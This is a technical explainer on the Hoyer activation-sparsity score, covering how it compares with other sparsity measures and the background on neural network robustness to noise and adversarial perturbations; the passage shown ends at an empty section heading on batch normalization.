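# Measuring activation sparsity with the Hoyer ratio, and testing whether sparser activations go with robustness

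## Background: activations, sparsity and robustness

The Hoyer score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a few entries dominate a list of numbers. It is 0 when all the entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. Neural network researchers apply it to the outputs of a network's internal units, where a high score means that a few units account for most of the activity. Some have found that networks with sparser activity keep more of their accuracy when noise or a deliberate attack corrupts the input. It is harder to establish whether sparsity and robustness go together in general.

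### What a layer computes

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, an image classifier designed for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) describes each layer of a slightly modified version for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel,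 so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

The first layer is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small blocks of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At each position, it multiplies the 27 numbers in the patch by the corresponding weights and sums the results. The filter moves one pixel at a time, and a one-pixel border of padding lets it be centred on edge pixels, so its outputs form a 32 × 32 grid, the same size as the image. The layer's 64 filters have only 1,728 weights in total but produce 65,536 activations per image, about 21 times as many numbers as the image contains.

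The output of one filter over all positions is a channel (Li and colleagues use the older term "feature map"). A spatial location is one position in the output grid, where every channel has one activation. One can therefore read the first layer's output as 64 channels of 1,024 numbers each, or as 1,024 locations of 64 numbers each. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels but only four locations, in a 2 × 2 grid. Sparsity scores computed across channels and across locations can be quite different for the same layer.

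All of VGG-16's hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), as their non-linear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) made an early case for ReLU, partly because it produces exact zeros, and reported that around half of the hidden units output zero right after random initialisation. Sigmoid units, a common earlier choice, start at about half their maximum output. Because an ordinary ReLU network is already fairly sparse without anything added to encourage it, any claim that a network is "sparse" needs a baseline.

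### Norms of a short vector

A norm measures the size of a vector, or list of numbers. Three norms matter for this subject, and the vector (3, 0, 4, 0) illustrates them. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7. Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(9 + 16) = 5, which is the ordinary geometric length. Its L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4.

Now compare that vector with (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). All three have an L2 norm of 5. Their L1 norms differ:

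| Vector | L1 norm | L2 norm | L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 10 | 5 | 2 |

For a fixed L2 norm, the L1 norm grows as the activity spreads over more entries. The Hoyer score is the L1/L2 ratio, rescaled and reversed so that higher means sparser. Some authors don't reverse it, so lower values in their plots mean sparser activations. For all scores below, 1 is the sparsest.

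### Three things called sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) gives the usual intuition that a representation is sparse when a small number of coefficients hold a large proportion of the energy (the sum of squares). This definition does not specify which coefficients to measure, and the literature on neural networks uses "sparsity" for at least three different properties.

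Activations are sparse when only a few units respond strongly to a given input. For example, the activity at a location is sparse if 6 of its 64 channels have large activations and the other 58 are at or near zero.

A network has sparse weights when most of its connection weights are zero, which saves storage and sometimes computing time. The Hoyer measure is also used for this kind of sparsity. Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, added the square of the L1/L2 ratio of each layer's weights to the training objective, so that training pushed small weights to zero but not large ones. They kept about 4,600 of the 266,200 weights in a small digit classifier without losing accuracy. This result doesn't directly show how many units are active for a given digit. A smaller network also doesn't need to have sparser activity. Li and colleagues removed half of the filters in VGG-16's first layer,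 along with many in later layers, and test error on CIFAR-10 barely changed (6.60%, against 6.75% before). This cut the first layer from 64 channels to 32, but all 32 could still be active at once.

The word "sparse" can also describe features that occur rarely in the data. Patrik Hoyer, for whom the score is named, gave the example of a doctor analysing patterns of disease, where most diseases are rare but each may cause a large number of symptoms. Neuroscientists draw a related distinction. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* distinguishes population sparseness (few neurons are active at any given time) from lifetime sparseness (an individual neuron responds to few stimuli). Activity can be sparse in one of these senses without being sparse in the other. Imagine 100 units and 100 images. If all the units respond to only the first image, every unit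 is highly selective, but the activity on that image is as dense as it could be. If instead a single unit responds to all 100 images and the rest stay silent, the activity on every image is maximally sparse, but that unit is not selective at all.

From here on, "sparsity" without a qualifier means activation sparsity: few active units for one input.

### Robustness and perturbation budgets

Noise robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy on inputs with added random noise. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy when an attacker makes small changes to the input to cause errors. For image classifiers, these changes can be too small for a person to notice.

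Researchers define a "small" change using a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm and a maximum size ε (epsilon) for the change under that norm. The norm determines how the attacker can distribute the change across the input. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

- Under an L∞ budget of 2/255, the attacker may shift every one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by two steps, and no single number by more.
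- Under an L2 budget of 0.25, the attacker may put everything into one number and shift it by a quarter of its range, or spread the change evenly, which comes to just over one step per number.
- Under an L1 budget of 24, the attacker may switch 24 numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched, or shift all 3,072 by about two steps.

The L∞ and L2 budgets overlap, but each allows changes that the other forbids. The L∞ budget allows a change of two steps in every number, but this change has an L2 length of about 0.43, which exceeds the L2 budget of 0.25. The L2 budget allows a change of 0.25 in a single number, which is far outside the L∞ budget. A network that withstands one kind of attack may therefore fail under another, so a statement about adversarial robustness means little unless the norm and ε are given.

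Chosen perturbations also do much more damage for their size than random noise does. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, tested a standard VGG-16 that classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 26.6% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 10.4% under an attack with an L∞ budget of 2/255, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. Yet noise of that strength has a typical L2 length of about 5.5, roughly thirteen times that of the longest perturbation the attack could use. The attack can be smaller because the attacker chooses the direction of the change, whereas most of the noise lies in directions that hardly affect the output. A property of the network might therefore help against noise and do little against attacks, so the two kinds of robustness need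 separate tests.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs perturbed to cause errors in its current state. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gets the label y of image x wrong, and let S be the set of perturbations within the budget. Training then looks for

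min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack. In practice, an algorithm approximates it by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss, then bringing the perturbed image back within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests, and found that networks needed considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

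This objective has no sparsity term, so adversarially trained networks are useful for testing whether robustness and sparsity go together. If they do, we might expect training for robustness alone to change the Hoyer score.

### Where the measure came from

The score predates all of this work and comes from Patrik Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004). Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of data by the product of two other tables, with no negative numbers in any of them. One table holds a set of building blocks, and the other records how strongly each block is present in each item of data. Since nothing is negative, the blocks can't cancel each other out, and on some data they are recognisable parts. On one collection of face images, they resemble mouths, noses and eyes. On another, whose images are less well aligned, plain factorization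 gives blocks that look like whole faces.

Hoyer noted that the method usually gives sparse results, but only as a side effect that the user cannot control. His algorithm lets the user choose a value of his sparseness score, then adjusts the L1 norm of a vector relative to its L2 norm until the vector has that value. When he raised the sparseness of the building blocks from 0.5 to 0.75 on the difficult face collection, they changed from whole faces to parts. With patches of natural images, he fixed the sparseness of the coefficients at 0.85, and the building blocks became oriented edges and lines instead of the round blobs that the plain method had produced.

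The score began as a target that the experimenter sets to get more interpretable parts. Measuring it in a trained classifier as a diagnostic is a later use, which Hoyer's results do not validate. The score is at least easy to apply to ReLU activations, since they, like the entries of his tables, are never negative.

### Why a link with robustness seemed likely

The expectation that sparser activations go with robustness comes from neuroscience. As *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts, Horace Barlow hypothesised that sensory neurons represent the outside world accurately with the fewest possible neurons active at any time. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this idea into a learning rule for a network that had to reconstruct natural images from sparse activity. The network's units came to resemble cells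 in the primary visual cortex, each tuned to an edge at a particular orientation and position. Glorot and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at once. Since brains also cope well with noisy input, it seemed plausible that sparse activity is part of the reason.

Neuroscience gives only limited support for a link between sparsity and robustness. The abstract of *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, a review by Olshausen and Field (2004), lists four possible advantages of sparse coding: greater storage capacity in associative memory, making the structure of natural signals explicit, easier read-out at later stages, and lower energy use. It does not list resistance to noise. Studies that recorded from the cortex have also reported both dense and sparse activity.

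Glorot and colleagues argued that almost any change to the input alters most of the entries in a dense representation, whereas roughly the same units stay active if a representation is both sparse and robust to small changes. Because they assumed robustness, their argument does not show that sparsity produces it. They also warned that too much sparsity reduces a network's effective capacity, although in their experiments on handwritten digits accuracy held up until about 85% of the activations were zero.

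A more mechanical idea is that silent units pass on no noise. Suppose that a ReLU unit's weighted sum is −0.5 on a clean image and noise shifts it to −0.4. The output is zero both times, so the unit passes none of the noise to the next layer. If the sum had been −0.05, the same shift would have switched the unit on. The protection therefore depends on how far below zero the silent units' weighted sums are. The Hoyer score doesn't measure this, because it is computed only from the outputs, and the unit's output on the clean image is zero in both cases.

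Cekic and colleagues redesigned the early layers of VGG-16 to produce sparse, strong activations, and they reported greater robustness to both noise and adversarial attacks. Such results leave two questions open. The first is what the Hoyer score measures when it is computed over a whole layer rather than a single short vector. The second is whether the score correlates with robustness across networks with different architectures and training methods, or whether the two happened to rise together in a few designs.

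## Computing the Hoyer score of one vector, and how it compares with other measures

### From a ratio of norms to a score between 0 and 1

The Hoyer score of a vector depends only on its L1/L2 ratio and its number of entries. Rescaling the ratio requires knowing its smallest and largest possible values.

Take a vector x with n entries, not all of them zero. Squaring its L1 norm gives

L1² = L2² + 2 × (the sum of |xᵢ||xⱼ| over all pairs of entries).

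The sum over pairs can't be negative, so L1 is at least as large as L2 and the ratio is at least 1. It equals 1 only if every product |xᵢ||xⱼ| is zero, which means that a single entry holds all the activity. For the upper limit, expanding the squares on the right-hand side confirms that

n × L2² − L1² = the sum of (|xᵢ| − |xⱼ|)² over all pairs.

A sum of squares can't be negative either, so L1² is at most n × L2² and the ratio is at most √n. It reaches √n only if all entries have the same magnitude. Together,

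1 ≤ L1/L2 ≤ √n.

Hoyer's formula takes the distance of the ratio below its maximum and divides it by the largest distance possible:

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

With four entries, √n − 1 is 1, so H is 2 minus the ratio. The vectors below all have an L1 norm of 4.

| Vector | L2 norm | L1/L2 ratio | H | Effective number of active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 0, 0, 0] | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 1, 0, 0] | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.6 |
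| [2, 2, 0, 0] | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 2 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The L1 norm is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish these vectors. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) supports a Hoyer-type penalty on activations by noting that the L1 norm penalises only the overall magnitude of the activity.

The score differs from the percentage of silent units. Half of the units are silent in [2, 2, 0, 0], but H is 0.59. If k of n units are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is √k and H = (√n − √k) / (√n − 1), so the same split gives 0.49 with six units and 0.33 with 64. A vector can also score high without containing any zeros. *Hoyer's sparseness measure*, an explainer from the statistical software company SAS, includes the vector (0.9948, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02), which scores 0.87.

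### The score as an angle

The ratio also has a geometric meaning. Replace each entry of x by its magnitude to get |x|, and let θ be the angle between |x| and the vector of n ones, which points in the direction of perfectly even activity. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product of |x| with the ones vector is the L1 norm of x, and the ones vector has length √n, so

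cos θ = L1 / (√n × L2), or L1/L2 = √n × cos θ.

The score therefore depends on the angle θ between |x| and the direction in which all units are equally active. When θ is zero, H is 0. When |x| lies along one of the axes, θ is as large as it can be for a vector without negative entries, and H is 1. This largest angle grows with the number of units, from 45° for two to 60° for four and about 83° for 64.

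Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change H, because the vector still points in the same direction. Reordering the units doesn't change H either.

### The effective number of active units

H has no natural unit, so a score of, say, 0.7 is harder to picture than the square of the L1/L2 ratio. The square runs from 1 to n and equals k when k units are equally active and the rest are zero. For [3, 1, 0, 0] it is 16/10 = 1.6, which is reasonable for one strong unit and one weak one.

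If we pick a unit at random twice, each time with probability proportional to its activation, the probability of picking the same unit both times is the sum of the squared shares. The effective number is 1 divided by this probability. For [3, 1, 0, 0], the shares of the two active units are 3/4 and 1/4, so the probability is 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625 and the effective number is 1/0.625 = 1.6.

Yang and colleagues penalized weights with the squared ratio because it behaves like a smooth version of the count of nonzero entries. Both have the same range, and rescaling the vector changes neither. *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) applies the same quantity to the membrane potentials of spiking units, the internal values that determine when a unit fires.

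To get from a published H to the effective number, compute (√n − H × (√n − 1))². For a layer with 64 units, this gives:

| H | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, out of 64 | 43.6 | 34.8 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

A difference of 0.05 in H between two networks can mean a large or small difference in activity, depending on where it falls on the scale. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the effective number, whereas going from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts it by only a fifth.

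### The same quantity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a measure of their own that turns out to contain the same information. The Treves–Rolls measure, or activity fraction, divides the square of the mean firing rate by the mean of the squared rates:

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n).

Cancelling the factors of n leaves (Σrᵢ)² / (n × Σrᵢ²), which is the effective number of active units divided by n, and also equals cos²θ. For [3, 1, 0, 0] it is 1.6/4 = 0.4. According to *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, the measure came from formal analyses of how much neural networks can store, and it works for both graded firing rates and units that are either on or off. That paper uses it for lifetime sparseness, whereas the Hoyer score of a layer's response to one input corresponds to population sparseness.

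Papers report the measure on at least three scales. *Creative destruction*, a simulation study of activity on mammal brain networks, uses the original form, a, which ranges from 1/n (sparsest) to 1 (perfectly even). *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* reports 1 − a, so that higher means sparser. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* divides 1 − a by 1 − 1/n, so that a single active unit gives exactly 1. On these scales, [3, 1, 0, 0] scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively.

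For a fixed number of units, all of these measures rank vectors in the same order as H, because each depends only on the L1/L2 ratio. Their values are not interchangeable, however. With 16 of 64 units equally active, H is 0.57 and the fully rescaled Treves–Rolls measure is 0.76.

The mean of the squared magnitudes equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so a = 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the magnitudes divided by their mean. The score therefore rises when the magnitudes vary more relative to their mean, whether or not any of them are zero. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's formula but describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". "Relative spread" would be more accurate than "skewness", but the caveat about sparsity is fair.

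### Reversed scales and how to convert them

Cekic and colleagues plot the L1/L2 ratio across channels, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, so lower values mean sparser activations. Their caption gives the range but not the formula, and there are two natural candidates. One subtracts 1 from the ratio and divides by √n − 1, which gives exactly 1 − H. The other divides the ratio by √n, which gives cos θ, with a minimum of 1/√n instead of 0. With 64 channels, a plotted value of 0.40 would mean an H of 0.60 under the first formula and 0.69 under the second. Comparisons at the same layer have the same direction under both formulas.

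The table lists the forms you are most likely to see and gives the value of each for [3, 1, 0, 0] as a check.

| Published quantity | Sparsest value | Densest value | Value for [3, 1, 0, 0] | Conversion to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1/L2 ratio, r | 1 | √n | 1.26 | (√n − r) / (√n − 1) |
| Squared ratio, q | 1 | n | 1.6 | (√n − √q) / (√n − 1) |
| Reversed Hoyer score, R | 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 − R |
| Ratio divided by √n, c | 1/√n | 1 | 0.63 | √n × (1 − c) / (√n − 1) |
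| Treves–Rolls, a | 1/n | 1 | 0.4 | √n × (1 − √a) / (√n − 1) |

The conversions from r, R and c to H are linear, so they also work on averages over many vectors of the same width. The conversions from q and a involve a square root, so converting an average of either one only approximates the average H.

### Awkward cases

The Hoyer score is undefined for an all-zero vector, which can occur in ReLU layers, because both norms are zero and the ratio is 0/0. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, explain that no value is obviously right because an all-zero vector is sparse if one counts important entries, but dense if one looks at how evenly the energy is distributed. The code in the SAS explainer returns a missing value, which seems the safest choice, provided that one also reports how many vectors were missing. Adding a tiny constant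 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero is common but worse, because the ratio becomes 0 and H becomes √n / (√n − 1), which is above the maximum of 1 (for 64 units, it is 1.14).

Nearly silent vectors pose a related problem. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vector whose five entries all equal 10⁻¹⁰. It is completely non-sparse because its entries are equal, even though they are all practically zero. H ignores scale, so it gives this vector the same score as one with five large, equal entries.

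The Hoyer score H depends only on magnitudes, so [3, −1, 0, 0] scores the same as [3, 1, 0, 0]. This doesn't matter after a ReLU, which leaves no negative values, but it can make a score taken before the ReLU misleading. For example, if the weighted sums of four units are [3, −3, −3, −3], their magnitudes are equal and H is 0. The ReLU turns them into [3, 0, 0, 0], and H is 1. Readers need to know where in the layer a published score was measured to interpret it.

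The Hoyer score depends on the choice of axes. The vector [1, 0] scores 1. Rotating it by 45° gives [0.71, 0.71], which scores 0, even though its length is unchanged and no information is lost. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) defines a sparsity function as a measure of how compact a signal is under a given basis. For a ReLU layer, the individual units are a reasonable basis because the non-linearity acts on each of them separately. If a layer has no such unit-by-unit operation, the next layer's weights can absorb any rotation, and the score then depends as much on the choice of coordinates as on the activity.

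In a ReLU network, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes that unit's activation ten times as large without changing the function the network computes. If the activations were [1, 1, 1, 1], they become [10, 1, 1, 1], and H rises from 0 to 0.72. The score's scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when all activations are scaled by the same factor. Cekic and colleagues divide each unit's output by the L2 norm of its incoming weights before the ReLU, which removes the effect of this rescaling at that point in the layer.

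### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria. The first four criteria go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, which explains their names. If each entry in a vector is one person's wealth, a sparse vector describes a society in which a few people hold most of the wealth.

The measure that did best also comes from economics. To compute the Gini index, sort the magnitudes from smallest to largest, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, and take

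G = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of (cₖ / L1) × (n − k + ½) / n.

The Gini index G is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one of the n entries is nonzero. It can also be read from a plot of the share of total activity held by the weakest 10%, 20%, 30% of units and so on. Equal activity gives a diagonal line, and G is twice the area between that line and the actual curve.

The examples below start from [4, 0, 0, 0] in the first row and from [3, 1, 0, 0] in the others.

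| Criterion | Requirement | Vector after the change | H | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving activity from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | [3, 1, 0, 0] | 1 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by the same number changes nothing | [30, 10, 0, 0] | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | [4, 2, 1, 1] | 0.74 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.31 |
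| Cloning | Joining a vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | [3, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0] | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Bill Gates | Making one entry ever larger eventually raises sparsity | [30, 1, 0, 0] | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | [3, 1, 0, 0, 0] | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.63 → 0.70 |

The Robin Hood property comes closest to what people mean by sparsity. H satisfies it because the transfer lowers the sum of squares, here from 16 to 10, without changing the L1 norm, so the L1/L2 ratio goes up and the score goes down. The L1 norm on its own fails this test because the transfer doesn't change it.

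The Bill Gates criterion requires only that, for every entry, there is some point beyond which increasing that entry raises the score. For example, increasing the second entry of [3, 1, 0, 0] from 1 to 3 makes the vector more even, so H falls to 0.59. H starts to rise only when the entry goes above 3.

Some of the criteria follow from others, so counting how many each measure satisfies somewhat overstates the differences between measures. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that any measure satisfying Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also satisfies Babies. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index satisfied all six criteria. The Hoyer score came second, failing only Cloning. Hurley and Rickard note that both measures satisfy all six when the number of entries is fixed.

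Some measures outside that group of fifteen also satisfy the criteria. Maronidis and colleagues constructed a family of measures that do, and the Gini index is its simplest member. Pastor and colleagues list the Gini index as failing the cloning test because they normalise it differently. Their version gives 0.50 for [3, 1, 0, 0] and 0.56 for that vector joined to a copy of itself. Anyone using the Gini index to compare layers of different widths should check which formula their software uses.

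### What the failure of cloning costs

The Hoyer score fails the cloning test because its maximum is 1 at every vector length. [1, 0] scores 1, so passing the test would require its clone [1, 0, 1, 0] to score 1 as well. But [2, 0, 0, 0] also scores 1, and the Robin Hood criterion requires it to score higher than [1, 0, 1, 0]. No measure that gives 1 to every vector with a single active unit can satisfy both criteria. The Gini index avoids this conflict because its maximum depends on the vector length n.

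For neural networks, this means that the width of a layer affects its score. Suppose that 1 unit in 16 is active, all equally strongly, in layers of different widths:

| Units in the layer | Active units | H | 1 − cos θ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 128 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 512 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

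VGG-16's layers widen from 64 channels to 512. If the same fraction of channels were active in every layer, H would still fall from 0.86 to 0.78 with depth, and a reader might conclude that activity becomes denser in later layers. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids this problem if the layer has the same width in both.

Cloning is not obviously the right requirement, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it arguable for some applications. They argue that the measured sparsity should settle down as more values are drawn from the same distribution. But 32 active units can represent more than 4 can, and someone interested in the absolute number would want the score to reflect this. H meets neither requirement. When a layer grows from 64 units to 512, H falls from 0.86 to 0.78 if the active fraction stays the same, and rises from 0.86 to 0.95 if the number of active units stays at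 4.

The fourth column of the table offers a simple repair. Diao and colleagues propose a "PQ Index" for deciding how many weights to prune from a network. Its general form uses any two norms of suitable order, and with L1 and L2 it is 1 − (L1/L2)/√n, or 1 − cos θ. They prove that it satisfies all six criteria. Pastor and colleagues had earlier listed essentially the same ratio, under the name pq-means, among the measures that pass the cloning test. It differs from the Hoyer score only by a factor:

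H = (1 − cos θ) × √n / (√n − 1).

The factor is 1.14 for 64 units, 1.05 for 512 and 1.02 for 4,096, so the distortion matters mostly for narrow layers. In Hurley and Rickard's simulation, with values drawn from a Poisson distribution, the Hoyer score did stabilize as the number of values grew. The repaired version has a maximum of 1 − 1/√n, so a single active unit in a layer of 64 scores 0.875 instead of 1.

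### What random activity scores

Random numbers score above 0, so a score needs a baseline. For a wide layer, replacing the averages in cos θ with their expected values gives the estimate cos θ ≈ (mean magnitude) / (root mean square). Normally distributed values with mean zero have a mean magnitude of √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations and a root mean square of 1 standard deviation, so cos θ is about 0.80. *Creative destruction* gives a reference value of 0.64 for standard normal data on the Treves–Rolls scale, which is the square of this ratio, 2/π.

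A ReLU sets about half of such values to zero. The mean drops to 0.40 and the root mean square to 0.71, so cos θ is 0.56. The table also includes two other common distributions.

| Independent random activations | H, 64 units | H, 512 units | Effective share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 75% |
| Gaussian, mean zero | 0.23 | 0.21 | 64% |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 0.31 | 50% |
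| Gaussian after a ReLU | 0.50 | 0.46 | 32% |

The last row is roughly what to expect from an untrained ReLU layer, so a trained layer of 64 channels that scores 0.5 is no sparser than an untrained one. The effective share in this row is 32% rather than 50% because the active units differ in strength.

The baseline depends on the average of the weighted sums. If that average were one standard deviation below zero, only 16% of the units would be active and H would be about 0.8, even though the activations would still be entirely random. A high score alone therefore does not show that a network has learned to assign particular units to particular features. The score is best compared with that of the same architecture before training.

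### Comparison with simpler measures

The most obvious alternative is the active fraction, the share of units above some threshold. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports its complement, the fraction of inactive units, alongside the Treves–Rolls measure. For recordings from several neurons at once, it treats anything up to four spikes as inactive. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) reports both the share of zeros and Hoyer's score for its results, and describes them as different definitions of sparsity.

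A count of nonzero entries is easy to understand, but Hurley and Rickard consider it "completely inappropriate" when there is noise, because an arbitrarily small value counts as much as a large one. Counting only entries above a threshold helps, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Maronidis and colleagues add that counting nonzero entries ignores changes in their size.

Another option is top-k energy, the share of the sum of squares in the k strongest units. It follows directly from the usual intuition about sparsity, but it requires choosing k. The next table compares the measures on four vectors of 64 units.

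| Activations | H | Effective number | Gini index | Active fraction (above 0.01) | Top-4 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units at 1, 60 at 0 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.94 | 6% | 100% |
| 4 units at 1, 60 at 0.02 | 0.77 | 6.7 | 0.71 | 100% | 99% |
| 16 units at 1, 48 at 0 | 0.57 | 16 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 unit at 1, 63 at 0.05 | 0.59 | 14.9 | 0.23 | 100% | 87% |

The second vector is the first with a faint background added. The active fraction goes from 6% to 100%, which is misleading if the background is only noise. Top-4 energy hardly changes, since squaring makes the weak values negligible. The Hoyer score and the Gini index change by intermediate amounts, with the Gini index changing more.

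The measures disagree about which of the last two vectors is sparser. Their Hoyer scores are nearly equal, with the last vector's slightly higher. The vector with 16 active units is much sparser by the Gini index and the active fraction, but much less sparse by top-4 energy. The measures disagree because the last vector's strong unit holds 86% of the energy but only 24% of the summed activity, while its 63 weak units together hold the other 76%. Whether this vector is sparse depends on whether many weak activations matter in the application.

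The effective number gives only a lower bound on how many units one needs to keep, and this bound can be far below the actual number. Diao and colleagues prove the bound for pruning weights, and it also holds for activations. Suppose one keeps only the strongest units, and the summed activity of the rest is at most η times that of the units kept. Then the number kept must be at least the effective number divided by (1 + η)². For the last vector and η = 0.1, this gives 14.9/1.21, so at least 13 units. The actual number needed is 57, because so much of the activity lies in the weak units.

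### When to use which

The Hoyer score is a sensible default for comparing two networks at the same layer and width. It needs no threshold, it changes only slightly when the activations change slightly, and results in other papers are often on the same scale or can be converted to it. Reporting the effective number alongside the score helps readers judge whether a difference is large.

For comparing layers of different widths, 1 − cos θ is better, or equivalently the effective number divided by n. Hurley and Rickard's version of the Gini index also works here, and is preferable when weak activity matters. The active fraction suits questions about inactive units, such as how many units pass nothing on to the next layer or how much computation one could skip. After a ReLU the zeros are exact, so the threshold can be zero and the usual objection to counting mostly no longer applies. Top-k energy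 is useful mainly when the network's design already sets k.

Weak activity may well matter for robustness, since a unit that is barely on can still pass on noise. The Hoyer score alone can't distinguish a layer with 16 strong units and 48 silent ones from a layer with one strong unit and 63 weak ones. Reporting the active fraction or the Gini index as well would distinguish them with almost no extra computation.

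## Scoring a whole layer: channels, locations and averages

For each image, a convolutional layer produces a block of activations arranged by channel, height and width. The Hoyer formula takes a single vector, so a researcher has to decide where in the layer to read the activations, which of them to group into one vector, how to average the resulting scores, and what to do with vectors that contain only zeros. Different choices can give scores of 0 and 1 for the same activations.

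### Where to read the activations

Papers often use "layer" to mean a block of several steps. In Cekic and colleagues' baseline VGG-16, each block consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a batch normalization. To read the activations, researchers usually attach a forward hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen component produces its output. *Towards robust, interpretable neural networks via Hebbian/anti-Hebbian learning* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022) describes software that attaches hooks to every component of a given type. The same network gets different scores depending on whether the hooks are on the ReLUs or the batch normalizations.

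The score also depends on the type of non-linearity. Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, recorded activations from a layer of 256 sigmoid units, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the weighted sums are drawn from a standard normal distribution, 256 sigmoid units score about 0.08, while 256 ReLU units with the same weighted sums score 0.46. Scores from sigmoid and ReLU layers are therefore not comparable, even at the same width.

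The network should also be in test mode. Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero, which inflates the score. Dropping half of 512 random ReLU activations raises H from 0.46 to 0.63. Khan and Stavness (2019) avoided this problem in *Sparseout*, which proposes a variant of dropout with a parameter, q, that pushes activations towards more or less sparsity. They measured the Hoyer score during testing, with the random perturbations switched off, so any differences were in the trained networks and not in the random masks. Values of q below 2 raised the score and values above 2 lowered it.

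### What batch normalization does to the score

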